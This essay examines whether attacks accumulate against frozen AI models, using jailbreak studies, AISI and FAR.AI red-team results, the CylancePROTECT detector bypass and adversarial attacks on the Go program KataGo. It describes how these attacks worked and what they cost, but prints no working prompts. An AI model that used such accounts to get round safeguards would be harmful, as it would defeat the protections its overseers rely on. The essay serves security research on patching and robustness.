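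All of these curves assume that every request breaks eventually. A Beta distribution allows chances arbitrarily close to zero but gives no weight to zero itself. If a model were unbreakable on some requests, the curve would level off, but no practical number of tries could distinguish that from a chance of one in a billion. When Biroli used stricter criteria for harmful answers, up to 43 of the 400 requests never broke, and we can't tell from the data which of them would have broken with more tries.

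Measured success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B, an old small model, 100 times each in their original wording. Llama failed on all 50 requests when they counted any reply that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, but on only half when another language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing answers. Repetition makes such disagreements worse, because each try is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will count about 63% of requests as broken after 100 tries, even if the model never misbehaves. Some of the measured growth in success rates probably comes from such errors.

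An attacker's tries keep adding up against a frozen model, whereas a patch that lowers the chance of success per try makes past failures a less useful guide to how many more tries an attacker will need. Even without patches, an operator can limit how many tries anyone gets. For example, a stored AI judge that hears three cases a year receives 300 inputs in a century. If every input came from an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%, compared with about 3% if the chance per try were 1 in 10,000.

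### The rising cost of new flaws

A good objection to the idea that attacks pile up is that each new one takes longer to find than the last, because attackers run out of easy weaknesses. In the invented example, they find about 20 new families a year at the start, 4 a year after a decade and 0.8 a year after a century.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this effect in ordinary software. Fuzzing is a way to look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

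S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

For small p_i this is practically the same as K(t), with inputs in place of years. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new flaws, or fewer. Finding new flaws at a steady rate therefore takes exponentially growing effort. The effort needed is probably even higher than they estimated, because they simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timing of real runs, which assumes that machines coordinate perfectly.

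They illustrate the result with an invented case. Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month.

This is reassuring for Google only because it fixed the first five. On a frozen system those five would still be open, and an attacker would not need 250 million machines. Böhme and Falk also found that 512 machines needed less than a minute to expose the known vulnerabilities that had taken one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. Even an attacker who works alone and reads no one else's work could rediscover a frozen model's easy weaknesses with little effort, and with less over time. The growing difficulty of finding new flaws is therefore a better argument for patching than for freezing.

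It also assumes that attackers keep using the same tools. A frozen model's defences stay as they were when its developers froze it, while attackers' software for finding weaknesses keeps improving. If attackers' effective effort grows exponentially, it can offset an exponential rise in the effort needed to find new families, which is how attackers in the bottom row of the table found 794 families. Besides speeding up the search, better tools may find kinds of weakness that the old ones never would have found.

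Plenty of evidence, most of it indirect, shows that the tools are improving. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months in 2025. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 two OpenAI models beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the institute had built. Attackers can soon get such abilities in models they run themselves, since AISI estimates that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. These figures measure skill at breaking into computers, not at finding jailbreaks, so none of them gives a growth rate for the discovery model. More direct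 evidence came in February 2026, when AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers can use the same tools. If they still patch the model, they can search it for weaknesses with next year's software and fix what they find. If they have frozen it, they can only block new attacks from outside, with a guard or limits on what the model may do.

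Attackers' effort could also shrink. Few people will spend time attacking an old chatbot that nobody uses, and K(t) stops growing when people stop searching. This is unlikely to help in MacAskill's example, because the reward for misleading the stored judge would grow with the regime's power.

### Sharing and identical copies

The discovery model assumes that attackers share everything they find. Without sharing, each would know much less. Suppose ten groups search the invented model separately, each as hard as the whole community did before. After one year, each group knows about 16 families. If they share everything, each knows about 76, because together they have done ten years' work. If a hundred groups shared, each would know 186.

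Sharing also lowers the skill an attacker needs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into simple components and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. Some successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, which the researchers say anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. Expertise still helped a great deal. On some models, someone who could learn from the results and refine the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

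Patching gives attackers a reason to keep jailbreaks secret. An attacker who publishes a working jailbreak for a model that is still maintained can expect its developers to see it and fix it. On a frozen model, publishing a jailbreak doesn't make it stop working sooner, unless someone maintains a guard for the model. Attackers therefore have one less reason for secrecy, though they may still want to hide what they know from rivals.

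Identical copies multiply the damage in another way. An input that works on one copy works on all of them. (A model that picks its words at random may not respond in the same way each time, but every copy has the same chance of failing.)

Suppose a misleading document has a 10% chance of exploiting a weakness in a given model. If three different models decide by majority vote and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that the document misleads at least two of them is 2.8%. If three identical copies vote, the chance is still 10%, because either all of them have the weakness or none of them does. Using different models would help, although real models may share some weaknesses, and their designers would have to give them all the same goals. FAR.AI's tests suggest that the overlap is far from complete. The same toolkit produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the two weakest models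 and none on the two strongest, though this is probably due more to the quality of their safeguards than to the models being different.

A leak of the weights would make matters worse, because attackers could then test attacks on their own copy. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This is partly because anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals directly or switch off the guard. However, a changed copy is no longer the same model, so only what attackers learn from an unchanged copy helps them attack the original.

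### The UK institute's safeguard tests

Xander Davies leads the AISI team that attacks leading models to test their safeguards, often together with the companies that make them. The team's best-known result compares two models released six months apart. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak in each model for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes on the earlier model, using an attack that was already public. On the later model, the expert needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

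These times come from two different models, and companies had added further safeguards in the meantime, including extra safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker repair of known jailbreaks. The later model was harder to break partly because it was better defended, so the roughly 40-fold difference doesn't show how much time attackers save by reusing a shared attack instead of finding a new one. Those defences may also be why no public attack worked on the later model.

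The team also compared jailbreaks on a single model. Davies says one for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Davies attributes this 30-fold difference to the company's investment in protecting a narrow set of topics. Better safeguards could therefore account for most of the 40-fold gap between the two models, but the tests don't show how much of it is due to the public attack.

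The 10-minute result does show that a public attack that still works takes very little time to use. If the later model were frozen and someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker would presumably need minutes rather than hours. Only the first attacker would have had to spend the 7 hours. On a maintained model, a successful repair would force attackers to look for another jailbreak.

Results from 2026 suggest a similar range of difficulty for well-defended models. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the lab's team had broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The earlier 7-hour test involved a different model and a different kind of request, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened.

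FAR.AI estimated that a low-effort attacker using its toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Even that is a modest sum for an attack that would work indefinitely on every copy of a frozen model. If better tools halved the cost of the same search every year, a $14,000 search would cost about $14 after ten years. A failed search also doesn't mean that there is nothing to find, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

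## What happened to systems that were left unchanged

The historical evidence on whether attacks accumulate against unrepaired systems is patchy, because people rarely leave a valuable system unrepaired and then count the attacks on it for years. Most of the evidence comes from systems that resemble a frozen model in some ways but not others. The table lists them roughly from least to most similar, except that cryptography comes last because its designs are fixed but not learned from data.

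| System | Learned from data? | What its makers did about known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Popular software, 1999–2008 | No | Issued repairs and new versions |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | No | Repaired it throughout |
| CylancePROTECT, a malware detector | Yes | Changed the model and the software around it |
| GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model | Yes | Released newer versions |
| Open-weight language models | Yes | Could release newer versions, but not change copies already downloaded |
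| Cryptography now in use | No | Users are moving to different designs |

### The quiet months after a release

The discovery formula K(t) predicts that attackers working with constant effort find flaws fastest at the start, while the easy ones are still there. Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), found a different pattern in 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 431 of the releases (62%), the wait from release to the first publicly known flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. They called this the honeymoon effect. Across the releases, the median time to the first published flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

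Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn a system. After the first discovery, they may know where to look, have reusable tools, or be joined by other attackers. The flaws were often old. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a new version also affected at least one earlier version, where nobody had noticed it.

The 62% figure is only moderately above 50%, and it comes from a sample whose releases share a lot of code. If people found flaws at random and at a steady average pace, the first wait would be the longer one in half of cases, and the median ratio would be 1. Some new versions were also open to already public attacks on the day they came out. When Clark and colleagues took those into account, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which is what chance alone would give.

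K(t) measures attackers' effort, which may be low at first and rise as they learn the system, so it can account for a slow start. A quiet first few months should therefore give the owner of a newly frozen model little reassurance.

### OpenBSD with and without its repairs

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter collected the flaws reported in it over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and traced each to the version that introduced it. They grouped closely related flaws that became known within a few days of each other, so their total is closer to a count of attack families than of individual bugs.

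At the end of the period, at least 61% of the code was unchanged since version 2.3, and 87 of the 140 reported flaws (62%) dated from that version or earlier. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second (a total of 86, not 87). Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one fitted acceptably. Based on that model, they estimated that people were finding an original flaw about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end, and had found about two-thirds of them by then. Half of the original flaws found had taken more than two and a half years to surface.

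OpenBSD's developers repaired these flaws as they learned of them, so the study shows old code improving under repair. But a computer set up with version 2.3 in 1998 and never updated would have had 58 publicly known flaws by early 2002 and about 87 by late 2005, with roughly nine more becoming known each year.

That estimate may be too low, because Ozment and Schechter left out flaws that affected only old versions. If a developer happened to remove a flaw while rewriting something else, and somebody discovered it later, the count would leave it out even though the neglected computer still had it. On the other hand, attackers can't always exploit a known flaw, and the list includes minor flaws and some in features that are off by default.

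Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020 and 263 flaws. The number of flaws per line of code fell with almost every release, because developers kept repairing the ones they learned of. The newest releases look better than they are, since some of their flaws haven't been found yet. In newly written code, flaw density rose and fell from release to release with no overall improvement, so today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

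By a cautious estimate, half of the flaws in OpenBSD survived for more than 477 days before a repair came out, and one in ten for more than seven years. Shi and colleagues found only 90 published exploits (working attacks) for OpenBSD, which had 263 flaws. For the web browser Firefox, they found 128 exploits and 1,630 flaws. The neglected computer would therefore probably have faced far fewer than 87 ready-made attacks, though a determined attacker could have written more.

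### Does finding flaws use them up?

Before *Milk or Wine* came out, Rescorla had doubted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that finding and repairing flaws makes the remaining ones noticeably scarcer. Rescorla took one fixed version of each of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and counted the flaws people found in it as it aged. None of the four showed a clear downward trend. When Rescorla instead grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

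Pooling all 1,391 flaws did produce a decline, but Rescorla warned that the method exaggerates it, because programs released during the study hadn't existed long enough to have old flaws. Even on this favourable estimate, finding half of the remaining flaws takes years. The paper gives this half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and its fitted curve works out at 2.8.

Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates because they could check OpenBSD's complete record of code changes. But they chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard on security, so their result may not apply to systems whose developers are less careful. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports might mean that flaws had become scarce or that searchers had lost interest. A steady rate might mean that better tools were making up for the growing scarcity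 of flaws.

Both studies imply that known flaws accumulate in a system that nobody repairs. People found 111 flaws in Windows NT 4.0 in less than seven years, or about 16 a year. On an unrepaired copy, the total would have grown at a roughly steady rate if Rescorla is right, and more slowly over time if the OpenBSD pattern is typical. The disagreement matters more for a maintained system. If flaws run out, repairing them makes the next one harder to find. Otherwise, each repair closes one hole but leaves attackers about as likely as before to find another.

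Rescorla was mainly interested in whether publishing flaws does more good than harm. Publishing a flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public,

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, C_private is the cost of secret attacks before publication, and C_public is the cost of attacks after it. If p is 20%, secret attacks would have to cost more than four times as much as public ones.

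Rescorla assumed that a fix is released when a flaw is announced, and that public attacks fade as people install it. Public attacks on a frozen model may never fade, which would make C_public larger and publication harder to justify, unless publishing the flaw helps someone update a guard.

### A bypass for a malware detector

Unlike the software above, the antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a learned model to judge whether files were malicious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that the model was strongly biased in favour of files that resembled a particular video game. According to Skylight's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, exploiting this bias got all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, along with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

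CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said the attack reportedly succeeded about 85% of the time and that the company's own tests had found a rate of 50%. It judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed Skylight's claim that the technique was a universal bypass, saying that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. That distinction matters to customers, because another part of the product might still have detected a file that got past the model. But one weakness in the model had still made a large share of malicious files look harmless.

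By 21 July, three days after it learned of the flaw, the company had fixed the version that scored files online. It later said in a statement in CERT/CC's *Cylance Affected* (2019) that customers had received the patch automatically. According to Panettieri's *BlackBerry Cylance Addresses Security Issue*, the company added checks for tampering to the software that prepares files for the model, made the model better at noticing when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

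If the company had frozen the model, it could have made only the first of these changes, the added checks, in full. The checks work like a guard, while the other two changes altered the model or what it looked at. Nobody has published how well the checks would have worked alone, so we can't tell how much protection a frozen detector would have lost.

This was a single discovery, so it isn't evidence that attacks accumulate. It does show how much one attack family can achieve against a learned model, since an attacker could use the same trick on a whole collection of malicious files. If the model had stayed unchanged, the trick would presumably have kept working, including on malware written later.

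### Jailbreaks that people shared in 2023

Language models such as ChatGPT offer a closer comparison. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on websites, Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that posted them did so only once, but 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

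Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. Groups with more than nine prompts circulated for 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for smaller groups. The team suggests that people kept passing on the prompts that worked and soon dropped the rest. One group took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, partly because the people sharing its prompts asked each other not to post them in public, where they might be detected. One would expect such secrecy while a company is still repairing its model.

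To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. They ran these tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 and also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an answer.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average prompt, large groups | Best prompt, large groups | Best prompt, small groups |
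|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

The rates in the first column are high because the forbidden topics included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which the model often helped with when asked directly. The jailbreaks made more difference on dangerous topics. The March version answered questions about illegal activity 5.3% of the time without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak prompt, and every time with the best one.

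Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for over 240 days, but that doesn't show it worked throughout that time. When OpenAI released a new version between March and June, the prompts worked almost as well as before, which is better evidence that jailbreaks last.

The March version is the closest example here to a frozen model under attack. Some of the prompts Shen and colleagues tested on it were from as late as December 2023, so attackers had had nine more months to write them. But the results don't compare older and newer prompts on the same version, so they don't show whether attacks accumulated. The groups of prompts that appeared last weren't necessarily more effective.

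By November, about 71% of the prompts from the large groups were working less than 10% of the time. A user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using the average prompt. When the researchers used the failed prompts to ask harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves. It may have been a patch, a guard or both.

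OpenAI had blocked many known versions of these attacks without removing the weaknesses behind them. Small changes to the wording raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original rate. Counting the prompts that stopped working would therefore exaggerate what the update achieved.

### Models that nobody can recall

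The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version later, but it can't patch or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Each copy stays frozen until its owner changes it.

Shen and colleagues also tried their prompts on three small open-weight models from the spring of 2023. Although people had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT, the best one worked 97.3% of the time on ChatGLM, 95.0% on Vicuna and 93.9% on Dolly. Dolly's figure means less, because it answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. OpenAI's November safeguard did not protect these models. An unaltered copy of Vicuna from that spring, run with the same settings, should be just as easy to jailbreak today.

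Attackers have little reason to collect jailbreaks for an open-weight model, since they can run it themselves and remove its refusals directly. This makes open-weight models less useful than they might seem for studying how attacks accumulate. If few people publish new jailbreaks for an old open-weight model, it may only be because few people need them.

Jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs matter more when someone other than the attacker is running the model. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to read loan applications. An attacker can't change the bank's copy, but can download an identical one and practise attacks on it, like Goodfellow's intruder with the face-recognition camera. The bank can at least switch to a newer model when it learns of an attack.

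### Cryptography under a stronger search

Widely used cryptography resembles a frozen model in other ways. The designs are public and fixed, identical copies run on a huge number of computers, and anyone who breaks one could gain a lot. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the weaknesses "have always existed", as the companies put it.

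Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, although the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

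The designs hadn't changed since earlier searches missed these weaknesses, but the searchers had become better. This is what happens in the discovery model when attackers' effort grows quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the usual practice in cryptography as trusting systems that have survived repeated attempts to break them. Survival is good evidence that a system can resist attackers like those who have already tried, but weaker evidence that it can resist attackers with much better tools.

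A cipher is a short design that specialists can analyse mathematically, whereas a language model has billions of weights that nobody designed individually. That probably makes the model easier to break, so the fact that some ciphers resisted attack for a long time is no reason to expect that a model will. The companies haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't work out how long each one lasted or how much harder the new search was.

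The two companies' main response is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Both had planned to finish moving to newer standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The newer standards use different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Until then, the companies are withholding their methods to give everyone else some time to move too. Secrecy is easier to rely on when it only has to last until the replacement is finished, but for a frozen model that nobody intends to replace, it would have to last indefinitely.

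Users can replace a broken cipher with any other secure one because its job, keeping messages secret, is easy to specify. MacAskill's regime stores its judge because the founders couldn't write down everything they wanted. If someone broke the judge, the regime couldn't simply order another with the same goals and different weaknesses, because its best record of those goals would be the weights of the broken judge.

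Better search helps defenders too. In August, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported on an industry letter whose signatories argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that "have accumulated for years". They also expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would require attacking one unchanged language model repeatedly over several years, which none of these studies did. Researchers could store a model and, every year, give a team the same budget, the newest tools and a list of everything earlier teams had found. The team would retry the old attacks, look for new ones, and sort its finds into attack families. After a few years, the results would show whether new families were becoming harder to find, as in OpenBSD, or were still being found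 at a steady rate, as Rescorla suspected. They would also show whether better tools offset any increase in difficulty.

Some of this is possible in retrospect, because open-weight models from 2023 are still available unchanged. A team could attack one with the methods public in 2023, then add those from 2024, and so on. The hardest part would be deciding whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by their wording, but prompts with different wording may work for the same reason.

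A retrospective test also wouldn't measure how a large reward affects attackers, since few people now have a reason to spend a month breaking a small chatbot from 2023. A prize for each new attack family would help, but no research budget could match what an attacker would gain by misleading MacAskill's stored judge.

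## Whether patching makes a model harder to exploit

Attackers should eventually run out of weaknesses to exploit if every patch worked and lasted, as in the discovery model, and developers kept patching. A mathematical model from 2026 gives the conditions for this. Experiments in which researchers repeatedly attacked and patched the same program for playing the board game Go give some idea of how often real patches meet those conditions.

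### When repeated repair must succeed

Majumdar and Chavan (October 2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a defender who works in rounds. In each round the defender discovers some of the attacks that still work, through testing or reports of real incidents, and then updates the defence. They assume three things:

- Discovery: in every round, the defender has at least a chance ε of finding each attack that still works.
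- Repair: an attack that the defender finds no longer works in the next round.
- Retention: each update keeps the protection gained by earlier updates.

A single attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If there are N attacks, the chance that at least one survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. So the defender has stopped all of them by round t with probability at least

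1 − N(1 − ε)^t.

The rounds don't have to be independent, and testers can favour some attacks over others, as long as the chance of finding any open attack never falls below ε.

Suppose a model has 1,000 possible attacks, each round takes a week, and ε is 1%. The formula gives no guarantee for the first 687 weeks, because N(1 − ε)^t is still above 1. After 1,146 weeks, or about 22 years, it guarantees a 99% chance that no attack still works. Doubling the number of attacks would add only 69 weeks, but halving ε would roughly double the time needed, so the difficulty of finding the hardest attacks matters much more than the total number. In the invented model with 1,000 attack families, attackers had about a 0.1% chance per year of finding each of the hardest ones. If defenders did no better, the 99% guarantee would take about 11,500 years.

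The wait could be far shorter if each repair stopped many attacks at once. Suppose testers find one of the 1,000 attacks at random each round, possibly one they have already fixed. If each repair stops only the attack they found, they need 7,485 rounds on average to stop all 1,000. If the attacks fall into 20 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, they need an average of 72 rounds.

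### When new attacks keep becoming possible

The guarantee applies to a fixed, finite set of attacks. But developers often let models accept longer inputs and use more tools, which makes new attacks possible. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, puts many examples in the prompt to steer a model towards forbidden answers, so it works best on models that accept very long prompts.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the set keeps growing, the defender will still stop each particular attack eventually, but may never have stopped them all. For example, a defender might work through an endless numbered list of attacks, patching against one a week. Attack number 500 stops working in week 500 and never works again, but every week infinitely many others still work. The result is consistent with Vassilev's argument that any fixed set of guardrails is incomplete, because every version of the defence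 misses some attacks even though each attack is eventually stopped.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, suppose that one new attack also becomes possible each week. The number of open attacks then falls towards 100 and stays there, because with 100 open the defender finds about one a week, as fast as new ones appear. At that level, each attack stays open for about two years on average.

This is partly an argument for freezing. If a frozen model's inputs and tools also stay the same, no new attacks become possible, although the old ones remain. The guarantee would suit a developer who only repaired weaknesses, but few companies would want to limit themselves to that with a commercial model.

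### Keeping earlier repairs

If only half of the defender's repairs work, the defender is half as likely to stop each attack in a given round, so stopping them all takes about twice as long. Losing earlier repairs is worse, because the job may never end. Suppose that in the original example, with no new attacks, each weekly update has a 0.1% chance of reopening any given attack that an earlier update stopped. The number of open attacks then settles at about 91, however long the defender keeps working.

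Majumdar and Chavan therefore want developers to check retention after every update. They suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks that each new version of an input filter must block, and harmless prompts that it must let through. Without the harmless prompts, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Developers could use the same kind of list to test a patched model, but if the model picks its words partly at random, an attack that fails once may succeed on another try. Retesting also covers only the prompts on the list, so it could miss a patch that reopens the rest of an attack family.

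### An attack on a frozen Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game ought to be a favourable case for patching because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that plays to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the depth of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

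The team trained an adversary network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own side of the games, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. As the adversary improved, the team had it play stronger versions of KataGo and let those versions search more deeply.

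The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and that adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Researchers then trained another adversary against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often falls only a move before it loses the ring.

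This adversary won 97% of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The adversary isn't good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but reusing the attack took very little. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. As far as the team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although Go players had been using KataGo since 2019.

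### Patches to KataGo and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer began patching the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the patched program won all 50 test games against the original adversary while searching only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against patched versions of KataGo. It won 47% of games against the patched program searching 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

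In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the experiment with later versions. They report that adapting the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. It won less often against deeper searches. The table shows the win rates of new ring attacks at 4,096 visits and how much further training each adversary needed after its starting point. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

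| KataGo version | Earlier ring attack | New ring attack | Extra training for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before patching | None | 97% | 2,223 GPU-days |
| May 2023 | 0% (at 32 visits) | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 293 GPU-days |

The patches were very effective against attacks KataGo had trained on. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newest attacks to the training data, and the adversary that had won 65% of games against the December version won 3% against the May version. But after each patch, the researchers found another form of the ring attack that worked.

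The last column doesn't show that patching made KataGo easier to attack, because each later adversary started from an earlier one and its extra training is only part of the total. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the December 2023 attack took so long because of its slow training schedule and some bad luck. Wang and colleagues had found that each percentage point of win rate took more training after the first patch. Still, attackers can build on old work just as defenders can, and the final attack in the table needed little extra training partly because it started from earlier adversaries.

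Patching against rings did not protect KataGo from other kinds of attack. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to needlessly give away two stones. KataGo then couldn't take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After the developer added examples of this to the training data, the same adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 version.

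### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer devoted only a tiny share of training to these attacks, so more training against them might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues tried this over nine rounds, starting from the unpatched program and the original ring adversary. In each round they first trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the newest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's win rate stopped improving, they trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

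Here, v0 to v9 are the successive versions of KataGo, and a0 to a9 are the adversaries. The team trained v3 to beat a2, for instance, and then a3 to beat v3. They also played every version against every adversary and arranged the results in a grid, with one row per version and one column per adversary.

In the grid, when KataGo searches with at least 16 visits, each version usually beats the adversaries that came before it and does much worse against those that came after. For example, v3 can deal with a0, a1 and a2, but a3 and most of the later adversaries are a serious threat to it. Anyone who tested the newest model only on old attacks would think that patching had solved the problem, while anyone who tested the newest attack only on old models would think that the attackers were winning easily.

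Three of the adversaries, a5, a6 and a8, were exceptions and did badly against the versions they were trained to beat. The researchers doubt that those versions were more secure, because a9 later beat all of them, even when they searched deeply. More likely, the training of the three adversaries had got stuck. A developer whose testers fail to break a new patch could easily mistake that failure for evidence that the patch works.

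The grid is the closest thing we have to a direct test of a frozen model. Someone who had kept v3 would have been vulnerable to a3 and most of the adversaries trained after it, while someone who had updated to v9 would have been vulnerable mainly to a9 and any that came later. The grid isn't quite a test of accumulation, because the adversaries were a single line of attacks, each developed from the last.

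KataGo retained its defences against earlier attacks well, probably because games from every earlier round stayed in the training data. It therefore kept training against the old attacks while it learned to stop the new one. Most versions still lost a few percent of games to adversaries they had trained against, and more when they searched very little.

### New attacks on the final version

The researchers then attacked v9. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A new adversary, which had never played against the versions in between, won 81% at 512 visits. It started from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before that adversary had learned to attack rings, and found its own ring attack.

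The new adversary needed 1,401 GPU-days of computing, less than 5% of the 28,296 that went into v9. That figure overstates the attacker's advantage, because 21,681 of v9's GPU-days went into training the original KataGo to play Go. The other 6,615 went into making it more robust, mostly by developing adversaries for it to practise against, and the new adversary needed about 21% as much.

Repairing KataGo took little compute once the team had an attack to train it on. Over the nine rounds, they used 282 GPU-days to retrain KataGo and 5,114 to train adversaries, about 18 times as many. A developer who learns of attacks from other people could therefore patch a model with much less compute than one who wants to find the attacks first.

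Nine rounds of patching made v9 harder to exploit. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when v9 searched with 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which started from the finished ring adversary, won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. By comparison, the original adversary won 97% at 4,096 visits against the unpatched program. Only a9, whose training had followed the patches round by round, still won often against deep searches. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, likewise concludes that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

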